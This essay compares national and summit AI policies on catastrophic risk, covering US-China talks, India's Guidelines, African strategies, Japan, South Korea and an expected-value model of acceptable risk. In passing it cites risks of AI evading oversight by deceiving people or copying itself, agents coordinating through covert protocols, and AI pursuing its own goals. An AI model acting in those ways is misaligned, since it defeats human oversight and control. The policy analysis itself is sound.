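Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, says their May meeting in Beijing brought AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. In September, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent had proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump wrote the same week that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

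Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents after that summit, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They also established a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still limit the damage from an incident, though it wouldn't make one less likely. For example, if an AI system broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack.

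Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), only Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump names "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products. The account records one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and doesn't mention military AI.

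A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in their written accounts.

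| Commitment in 2026 | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | What it should produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | Announcements by both governments, September | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| AI always under human control | Chinese account, November, as Xi's words | Whether the United States agreed |
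| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, November | What the guardrails are |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports that the US tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). This kind of rivalry also changes what either country can expect to gain by waiting.

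### Guidance for officials, or diplomacy?

Observers disagree about whether Chinese statements on catastrophic risk guide decisions at home or mainly improve the country's standing abroad. There is good evidence of a diplomatic purpose. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) presents the document as a way to carry out Xi's global initiative and build consensus among governments. Both versions of the framework came with an official English translation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that the second offers a "China solution" to global governance.

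China also stands to gain from looking responsible. Roytburg argues that Xi's words in Washington let Beijing pose as the responsible party while it pressed for looser American controls on chips, and notes that they closely echoed speeches at the UN Security Council a day earlier. The similarity is weak evidence that Xi borrowed the language, because his 2023 initiative already contained the phrase about human control. But that initiative was also diplomacy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials promote it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and it appeals to developing countries mainly by promising them access to AI.

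Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the Framework is mostly for a domestic audience. The regulator released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different initiative about spreading AI through the economy. The first version of the Framework also had practical effects. Within four months TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since come into force. Xi also had his own reasons for concern, since a party that wants to control society has little reason to welcome uncontrollable technology. At a meeting of the Party's leadership in April 2025, he spoke of unprecedented risks from AI and called for early warning and emergency response, months before the same measures appeared in the AI Plus policy.

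The domestic reading is more convincing for the Framework as a whole than for its passages on catastrophe. The standards in effect so far deal with content, which the Party already wanted to control. A compulsory test for weapons knowledge would be much better evidence that the warnings about catastrophe guide decisions, as would a known case of regulators holding back a profitable model because they feared losing control of it.

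## India and African states: delay counted as a harm

"Our slumber worries me more than AI," Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, opens with the remark. Unlike the White House, which fears that delay would let a rival take the lead, governments in India and much of Africa fear that it would keep their people poor and sick for longer. They see delay as a harm in itself, one that people are already suffering.

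### India's Guidelines

The main Indian document is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). A committee that the ministry appointed in July 2025 wrote the text after an earlier draft had drawn more than 2,500 comments. The committee advises against a separate AI law for now. It wants regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India to apply existing laws to the uses of AI in their own sectors rather than regulate the underlying technology. It aims to "strike the right balance" between innovation and risk reduction, which it calls "seemingly competing but in fact complementary". Chinese officials describe the two goals in a similar way.

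Unlike the American and British plans, the committee names loss of control as one of its six categories of risk. But it describes the consequence as disruption of "public order and safety", and its safeguards suit an accident in a single sector. It recommends human review at critical decision points, and circuit breakers for automated share trading that is too fast for people to follow. It also warns that AI agents might coordinate through covert protocols. None of the six categories mentions biological or chemical weapons.

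The committee asks for an Indian method of risk assessment based on "empirical evidence of harm", with a national database of AI incidents to supply the evidence. It does not estimate the probability or severity of any risk itself. Companies could report incidents without fear of penalties. The database would soon show how often deepfakes ruin someone's reputation. It would contain no cases of an unprecedented disaster until one happened, though reports of near misses could give some warning.

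The committee does not treat irreversible harm separately. On liability, it notes a Reserve Bank panel's call for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors in finance. That is reasonable when a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate, because the bank can apologise and fix it, but not when a first error does permanent harm.

The committee puts the burden of proof on regulators. It says they should avoid compulsory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary" and give priority to "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". A "threat" could include a catastrophe that has not happened yet, which would give a determined regulator some grounds to act. But the committee names no event that would trigger a halt. India's AI Safety Institute would test systems and give advice, while sector regulators would keep the power to enforce. The action plan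 lists new laws for emerging risks among its long-term measures.

### When other things are not known to be equal

The third of the committee's seven principles, which it calls sutras, is "Innovation over Restraint". It reads: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Read strictly, the principle only settles cases where the expected benefit and harm are equal. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion to the economy, and its one serious danger is a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected benefit and harm are equal only if the chance of disaster is exactly 0.1%. At 0.01%, releasing the model has an expected net benefit of $9 billion, and at 1% it has an expected net loss of $90 billion. An official who knew the probability would almost never need the principle.

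Officials usually don't know the chance of disaster. If experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, nobody can show whether release would do more good than harm. Officials may then treat the benefits and harms as equal, in which case the principle favours release. That in effect assumes the chance of disaster is below the break-even point of 0.1%, although nobody has argued that it is. Withholding release by default would assume, with no better grounds, that the chance is above 0.1%.

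Wrongly blocking the model forgoes at most $10 billion, while wrongly releasing it could cost an expected $90 billion. For an app that advises farmers on pests, wrongly blocking it is the larger mistake, because farmers who get bad advice lose part of one harvest and the developer can correct the app. The principle suits the great majority of AI products in India but is a poor fit for frontier models, which the committee does not exempt.

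The Wire, an Indian news site, reads the principle as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators face uncertainty or competing interests. In a December 2025 statement, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) said that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Existing laws do restrict many harmful uses. But the committee left the classification of risks for others to develop, so officials cannot tell from the Guidelines whether a model with unknown dangers counts as high-risk.

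The principle favours only "responsible" innovation, so an official might hold that it doesn't protect the release of a frontier model whose knowledge of weapons hasn't been tested. The committee doesn't specify which tests would make a release responsible. At the launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, offered an even stricter reading, summing up the framework as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Taken literally, that would put restraint ahead of innovation. Official summaries have since leaned towards innovation. The key takeaways in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) present the framework as putting innovation over restraint and leave out the condition that other things be equal, which appears only further down.

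### What African governments emphasise

Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated each of these on its tone, its emphasis on development and on safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They decided against having software classify the texts because there were too few documents and they varied too much in length, type and language.

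All 14 strategies got a "high" rating for development. Nigeria's ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's presents the country as a hub for the continent. Ratings for safety varied much more:

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya, African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
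| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Low |

Even a "high" rating is weak evidence of attention to catastrophe, because "safety" here includes ethics, privacy and governance in general. Iluobe and Selvan therefore distinguish proximate risks from structural ones. Proximate risks, such as disinformation, biased decisions and cybercrime, come from systems already in use. Structural risks are slower and harder to reverse, and include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the erosion of democracy, and advanced systems that pursue goals of their own. Where African governments discuss safety, they nearly always mean proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing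 risk, but both sets of documents largely lack sustained discussion of structural risks.

The ratings are rougher than the table suggests. Iluobe and Selvan do not define the line between "medium" and "medium-high", and they report no check on whether a second reader would give the same scores. They give the number of countries with strategies as twelve in the introduction and thirteen in the methods section. They describe Ethiopia as focused on adoption and group South Africa's strategy with the more cautious ones, although Ethiopia's scores higher on safety. They classify Kenya's concern about the power of technology platforms as proximate, though it seems to fit their own structural category. They also left out some speeches because of language and translation problems.

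The main finding would hold even if readers disagreed a good deal about the ratings, because the gap is between "high" in every strategy and "low" in six of the 13 countries. But the study did not rate richer countries in the same way, so it cannot show that African governments neglect catastrophic risk more than others do. Its sample also covers only the countries most engaged with AI policy, since most African states have no AI strategy.

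### The case for putting development first

Poverty and disease kill people every day, and these victims can be identified, unlike those of a hypothetical catastrophe. A health minister with too few doctors has a strong reason to adopt software that reads chest X-rays, but little reason to assign scarce staff to a danger from other countries' laboratories. On this view, AI safety is a luxury for governments that have already met more basic needs.

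The argument gets stronger when it includes what a single government can achieve. Suppose AI-assisted diagnosis would save 10,000 lives a year in a country of 50 million, and the government postpones it for a year out of caution. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, including five million people in this country. If the government counts only its own citizens, the postponement breaks even when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points:

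10,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.002

If it counts all 800 million deaths, lowering the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 80,000 is enough to offset the 10,000 deaths. But keeping diagnostic software out of rural clinics would probably not achieve even that, because American and Chinese companies would go on training frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models. Withholding the software would therefore almost certainly lead to the 10,000 deaths while bringing almost no benefit.

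This reasoning applies less well to India. By August 2025 the Indian government was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 subsidised AI chips and supporting four start-ups that were building national models. If any of those models approaches the frontier, Indian rules will affect the global risk directly.

Iluobe and Selvan reply that the most important AI risks for Africa are disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which have already arrived. They also argue that technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent, so the apparent trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly a product of lobbying. Both points are fair, but neither answers the argument about catastrophe, because a minister could accept them, regulate deepfakes, and still see no reason to think about loss of control.

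The argument that delay is a harm supports adopting AI quickly, but it has much less bearing on how quickly anyone should build more powerful AI. A clinic in Lusaka can use today's models while Zambia's diplomats support compulsory tests for the next ones. Adoption and development are partly linked, because better models may bring better medicine and a worldwide slowdown would postpone it for poor countries too. Even so, the lives that existing software could save are not a reason to oppose testing future models.

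### Dependence, lock-in and votes

A country that builds no frontier models still depends on those who do. Alanoca and Okolo warn in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) about governments that build critical infrastructure on proprietary systems they cannot audit. When the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on one of them would have lost it because of a decision Kenya had no part in. A dependent country is also more exposed to the structural risks. If a supplier lost control of its system, or a few people used it to seize power, the country might have nothing to fall back on.

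Dependence is hard to undo, because contracts, data centres and technical standards outlast the governments that chose them. Iluobe and Selvan argue that governments which put off thinking about longer-term risks are narrowing their later options, a loss of option value. Their argument weakens the case for growing first and regulating afterwards. It supports early attention to the terms of adoption, such as a right to inspect a system and the ability to switch suppliers, which are a far smaller burden than a year without the software. It doesn't show that countries should adopt AI later, since those that wait may have to accept standards that others wrote without them.

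Poorer countries also have influence that doesn't depend on building models. African states hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote. They could not force an American or Chinese company to stop training a model, but they could help decide whether international bodies discuss catastrophic risk at all. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and planned its first session for Geneva in July 2026. Africa is barely present in the more technical forums. Ireri and colleagues (2026), cited by Iluobe and Selvan, report that only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African conditions.

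The case for development first is therefore sound on domestic adoption and weak on diplomacy. Supporting a declaration on catastrophic risk postpones no clinic.

### The summit declarations

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and their treatment of catastrophic harm has changed a great deal. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and called it "especially urgent" to understand the danger. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda took part, as did China and the United States.

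The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (May 2024), joined by 27 countries and the EU, drops the word "catastrophic" but is more specific about the risks. It describes two kinds of "severe" risk. A model might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. This was the closest the summit series came to a risk limit, although the ministers did not specify what should happen to a model that crossed a threshold. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also joined this statement, but China did not.

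The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was supposed to take up those proposals. It ignored them entirely, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, which also reports that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement. According to CEPA's *AI Summitry*, they feared slower innovation and thought security had received too little attention.

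Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, along with China, Russia and the EU. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries, and the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". The closest passage calls a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" important and recommends voluntary, industry-led measures. Most of the text concerns access to computing power, skills, science and economic growth. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) calls the declaration a bold start with "gaping silences".

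India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, acknowledged AI's risks at the summit but put the benefits first: "Once we honestly harness the benefits of AI ..." (Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*). With a catastrophic risk, the solutions have to come before the benefits, or at least alongside them.

One explanation for the change is that the organisers wanted many countries to sign. CEPA argues that they achieved this by design, with a text that creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Twelve African countries endorsed it, compared with three at Bletchley. But the needs of poorer countries cannot be the whole reason, because India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had already accepted much stronger language twice. The United States, the richest participant, also applied pressure. Michael Kratsios,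 the White House science adviser, reminded the summit that Vance had gone to Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", MeriTalk reports. Governments could have addressed both safety and development, as they did at Bletchley, where they warned of catastrophe and, two paragraphs later, welcomed policies to help developing countries use AI for growth.

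## Whether the documents underweight catastrophe

The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and India all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so each has accepted in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The table applies the five questions for a strategy to their own documents.

| | Names a catastrophe? | Estimates probability and severity? | Treats irreversible harm separately? | Who bears the burden of proof? | What would trigger a halt? |
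|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons, but not loss of control | No | No | Supporters of regulation | Nothing published |
| United Kingdom | Not in the growth plan; loss of control is in an unpublished register | For other emergencies, not for AI | No | Mainly regulators | Nothing published |
| European Union | Yes, including loss of control | Companies must estimate both | When identifying risks, not when accepting them | Developers of the largest models | Each company's own criteria; the Commission can request a recall |
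| China | Yes, in non-binding guidance | No | No | Companies, but only for content | "Circuit breakers" without a stated trigger |
| India and African states | India names loss of control; African strategies seldom discuss it | No | No | Regulators | Nothing published |

The ratings by Iluobe and Selvan bear only on the first question, so the other answers in the last row are India's.

None of these governments has published a probability for an AI catastrophe or a test result that would make it stop a model. They differ most over whether to name loss of control and who bears the burden of proof. Whether a government names a danger is also only loosely related to whether it acts on it. The White House left loss of control out of its Action Plan, yet the US government suspended foreign access to two frontier models in June 2026. Chinese officials describe the danger in some detail but are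 not known to have held back a model because of it.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI law requires the government to adopt a national plan. The first, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and to promote innovation while mitigating risks. Its main list of risks runs from hallucinations and bias to crime and cyberattacks.

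Less than seven months later, the Cabinet adopted a successor, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Officials now consider the risks "considerably more complex and serious" because of AI agents. They warn of large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and of AI that finds and exploits software flaws on its own. The police lead the response to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive terrorism, the Cabinet Secretariat runs cyber defence with eleven other bodies, and Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluates frontier models.

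The plan's governance section does not list loss of human control among the risks or specify a test result that would stop a release. Two of the plan's four principles encourage organisations to try AI first, learn from their errors and keep revising, in the spirit of a "perpetual beta". This works for software that a city hall can switch off, but organisations could not correct an error that caused an irreversible catastrophe.

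South Korea is closer to the EU. Its AI law, available in English as CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the law covers high-impact uses, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" models. Officials call the safety duties a world first. The EU is not a country, but its duties for such models had already applied for five months.

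According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a model counts as high-performance if training it took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Its operator may have to carry out a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Separate articles cover high-impact systems, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, and one system can fall into both categories.

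As in the EU, the duties do not depend on an estimate of probability. Enforcement is light for now. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised to suspend fines temporarily.

Japan therefore resembles the United Kingdom, with a plan for growth and several agencies that divide responsibility for the dangers. South Korea shows that a government can impose legal requirements on frontier models while promoting the industry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the law as doing both.

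### What wider surveys found

Several teams have compared larger sets of documents by counting or scoring their contents. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, May 2025) examined official texts from 11 countries, the EU and several international organisations, and measured how often ten keywords appeared as a share of all words. "Risk" made up 0.885% of the words in the EU's AI Act, 0.742% in the British documents and 0.516% in the American ones.

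They did not find the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with general abilities that match or exceed a human's, in any of the laws and policies. They suggest that lawmakers either think existing laws are adequate or expect to write special ones once somebody has officially acknowledged AGI. Waiting for that acknowledgement would be a poor plan, because officials would start work on the rules only after the systems had arrived.

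A study of American states gives clearer figures on how much attention benefits and risks receive. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up AI committees and that 18 had published reports. For each of nine sectors, such as health and education, they gave a report no points if it left out AI's benefits, one for a passing mention and two for a substantial discussion. They scored risks the same way, so across the 18 reports a sector could get at most 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services got 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No report mentioned a risk in agriculture.

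Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with a database of more than 700 AI risks, drawn from 65 research documents. These are five of its 24 categories:

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
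| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Elsewhere, the study gives a figure of 13% for mass harm in state reports, but no whole number of the 18 reports equals 13%. Three reports would be just under 17%.

The committees clearly paid little attention to extreme risks, but comparing them with the research documents exaggerates the gap, as Migineishvili and colleagues partly concede. The research documents are in the database because they classify AI risks, so they list many. A state committee might write five pages, and it has no responsibility for national defence. The share of researchers who mention a danger also doesn't measure how much weight a government should give it.

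Other researchers had different aims, so their results are less useful here. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They found that the United States is in a group with Brazil and Sweden, and China is in one with India and Japan, so countries do not divide into American, European and Chinese camps. But none of the eight themes is safety, so a strategy with a chapter on engineered pandemics could get the same scores as one that never mentions them.

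European AI strategies set fear against hope to create urgency, for example by warning about falling behind, according to *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026). The researchers analysed 22 strategies from the EU and neighbouring countries, held three interviews and observed three drafting committees over six months, but did not measure how readers reacted. Fear of falling behind is an argument for adopting AI faster, so a strategy can be full of alarm without expressing any fear of AI itself. The White House's talk of a race and Abiy Ahmed's remark about slumber reflect the same fear of falling behind.

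### Why counting words cannot measure weight

The results depend heavily on which documents the researchers choose. For the United States, Koundouri and colleagues used two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. For China, they used the internet regulator's rules on algorithms and generated content, but left out the AI Safety Governance Framework, which was then in its first version. Antoine and Chalmers, who used the Action Plan for the United States, acknowledge that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map.

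Short texts and translation also make keyword counts less reliable. China's scores in the keyword study are all multiples of about 0.046%, which suggests that the text has roughly 2,200 words and uses "risk" once. A second mention would have doubled the score. "Secure" scores zero, perhaps because a search for it misses "security", even though Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before launching some chatbots. And since *anquan* means both safety and security, the translator's choice of word can determine which keyword is counted.

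The biggest problem with counting mentions of risk is that most of them concern everyday risk. In the AI Act, "high-risk" is the legal label for uses such as screening job applicants, so every rule about hiring software adds to the count. The term "AGI" does not appear in the Act, although the Act refers to models that copy themselves. A count can also rise when policy barely changes. Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" would make the new term much more common in American documents, but it changed almost nothing in policy on risk.

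Even a perfect count would measure only attention, not weight, which is how much a government would give up to avoid an outcome. A one-sentence rule that can stop a release gives catastrophe more weight than a chapter of warnings does. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) present a tool that scores AI policies on five aims, including safety and industrial policy. They argue that every scoring system contains value choices about what to measure and how to combine the results, and they say their own scores measure a policy's emphasis, not whether it would work. Iluobe and Selvan write that strategies often promise more than governments can carry out in the near term.

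Scoring is better at detecting complete omissions. When none of 18 committees mentions AI pursuing its own goals, small changes to the scoring rules will not reverse the finding. But the finding covers only what the committees wrote, and they could have left the subject out for several reasons.

### What has changed since 2025

Koundouri and colleagues published their study just before several documents that were more explicit about catastrophic risk. By the end of 2025, the White House had named biological and chemical weapons in its Action Plan, and the EU's Code of Practice had required the companies that sign it to address loss of control. Chinese officials had proposed circuit breakers for extreme situations, and India's committee had listed loss of control as a risk. In 2026, South Korea's safety duties took effect, and the American and Japanese governments planned to measure how well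 frontier models can hack.

Several governments have become more specific about catastrophic risk at home, while international declarations have become less so. The Bletchley declaration referred to "catastrophic harm", but the New Delhi text does not contain the word "risk". The change in the declarations is therefore not good evidence that governments have lost interest in the subject.

### Kolt's argument about black swans

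In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that AI governance neglects rare, extreme events. Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for events with an extreme impact that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt observes that people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook such events. Conventional risk analysis makes this worse by encouraging officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. The market does not correct this, because AI companies are under pressure to outpace one another and do not pay for most of the harm they might do to society.

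Kolt examined American guidance and a draft of the AI Act, and identified three gaps:

- The rules did little about general-purpose models. The draft would have excused a developer whose instructions told customers not to use the model for high-risk purposes.
- They had few safeguards against misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.
- They protected individuals much better than institutions such as democracy.

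Governments have since narrowed the gap on general-purpose models. The final AI Act and the South Korean law impose duties on the largest ones, but the American order on frontier models is voluntary and covers only hacking.

They have made less progress on misuse. The EU, China, Japan and the United States all address AI-assisted weapons, but India's committee omits biological and chemical weapons from its six categories. Open-weight models remain a weak point everywhere. Kolt also objected to the European draft's exemption for scientific research. China's rules on generative AI similarly exempt research that a company does not offer to the public.

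The documents treat harm to institutions unevenly. The EU's Code covers large-scale manipulation, and the British *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers disinformation but doesn't score it. Most African governments say little about the concentration of power or the erosion of democracy.

Kolt also recommends that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules "place greater weight on worst-case outcomes", but does not specify how much greater. Kolt rejects putting safety above everything else, because regulation can also do harm, for instance by slowing research that would make AI safer. No government covered here has adopted such a weight for AI. The United States moved away from one when it restored the version of Circular A-4 based on risk neutrality. The EU's Code comes closest, since companies cannot cite a model's benefits to excuse its risks, but the companies choose how much risk is acceptable.

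Kolt's complaint about what governments leave out is therefore partly out of date, but the complaint about how they weigh extreme outcomes still holds. The psychological argument is weaker than it looks because biased perceptions of risk lead regulators to overreact in some fields and neglect others, as Carvão and colleagues note, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The bias therefore does not show which mistake a particular government has made about AI.

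### Possible reasons for the silence

Part of the record is consistent with governments neglecting catastrophic risks. British planners forecast up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus outbreak, and the Trump administration wrote its order on testing frontier models only after Mythos had exposed weaknesses in widely used software. Governments that endorsed the Bletchley warning in 2023 can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, but a government can accept a warning without assigning anyone to act on it.

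None of these governments has published evidence that it studied the danger and judged it negligible. Such a judgement would be a good reason to leave the danger out, but it would normally leave some record, such as an estimate or a review date. It would also need a defence, because even the lowest estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is well above the old minimum for inclusion in the British register. Governments that thought the risk negligible would also have little reason to pay safety institutes to look for it.

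A Zambian official could believe that the risk of catastrophe is serious but that nothing Zambia does at home will change it. That would explain a domestic strategy that doesn't mention the risk, but not silence about it in international talks.

Secrecy explains some of the gaps. The British government keeps its loss-of-control scenarios in an unpublished register, and the American order calls for a classified process to measure hacking ability. Both have sound reasons for secrecy, but it is a poor explanation for the missing halt rules, which work partly because developers know in advance which results would stop a release. Officials could publish the threshold and keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

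A better defence of a growth plan that ignores catastrophe is that other bodies are responsible for those risks. Japan assigns terrorism, cyber defence and model testing to different bodies, and American state committees can reasonably leave weapons to the federal government. This division works only if somebody compares the results. Suppose a growth ministry calculates that delaying a model by three months would cost £1 billion, and a security agency calculates that the delay would prevent £3 billion in expected losses. Both may be right, but if the growth ministry decides alone, the release goes ahead. In the United Kingdom, the same department is in charge of the AI growth plan and the AI risk register, so it is well placed to make the comparison, but it has not published one.

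Finally, strategies are political texts, and officials may never have meant them as procedures for making decisions. Bucher and colleagues observed drafting committees and concluded that the writers use rhetoric strategically and address the wider public as well as policymakers. A political purpose would also explain why governments change their language with the occasion, as India did when it endorsed both the Bletchley warning and the New Delhi text. If strategies are mainly meant to persuade, what they omit is weak evidence of what officials believe or do.

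But some of these texts also give instructions. The White House told agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and India's committee told regulators to prefer innovation when other things are equal. Officials can follow those instructions whatever the writers privately believed about catastrophe. When release is the default, officials decide without taking an unproven catastrophe into account.

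## What happens when the balance is calculated

None of the governments covered so far has publicly calculated how much catastrophic risk the benefits of AI could justify, but a few economists have. Their answers range from far below 1% to more than a third. Most of the difference comes from how much they assume extra wealth is worth to people who are already well off, which AI strategies don't mention.

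### The highest acceptable risk

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Jones simplifies the decision to a single gamble. If society adopts advanced AI and all goes well, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%. But there is a probability *p* that the AI kills everyone as soon as society adopts it.

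Let U be the total welfare of everyone over time, with extinction counting as zero. Adopting AI is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

The highest acceptable probability of extinction, p*, makes the two sides equal:

p* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI)

If a successful AI doubled total welfare, society should accept any risk of catastrophe up to 50%. If it raised welfare by only a tenth, the limit would be about 9%.

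The next step is to turn consumption into welfare. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, and the coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the added welfare falls. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, while at 2, every doubling adds half as much as the previous one.

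The following figures are an illustration and not Jones's own. Set today's consumption at 1, let a year of life be worth six years' consumption, and discount the future at 1% a year. With logarithmic utility, a year's welfare is 6 + log c, where *c* is consumption, and the total over time is 6/0.01 + g/0.01², where *g* is the growth rate:

- Without AI: 600 + 200 = 800
- With AI: 600 + 1,000 = 1,600
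- p* = 1 − 800/1,600 = 50%

With risk aversion of 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, which is again 6 today. The total is 7/0.01 − 1/(0.01 + g):

- Without AI: 700 − 33.3 = 666.7
- With AI: 700 − 9.1 = 690.9
- p* = 1 − 666.7/690.9 = 3.5%

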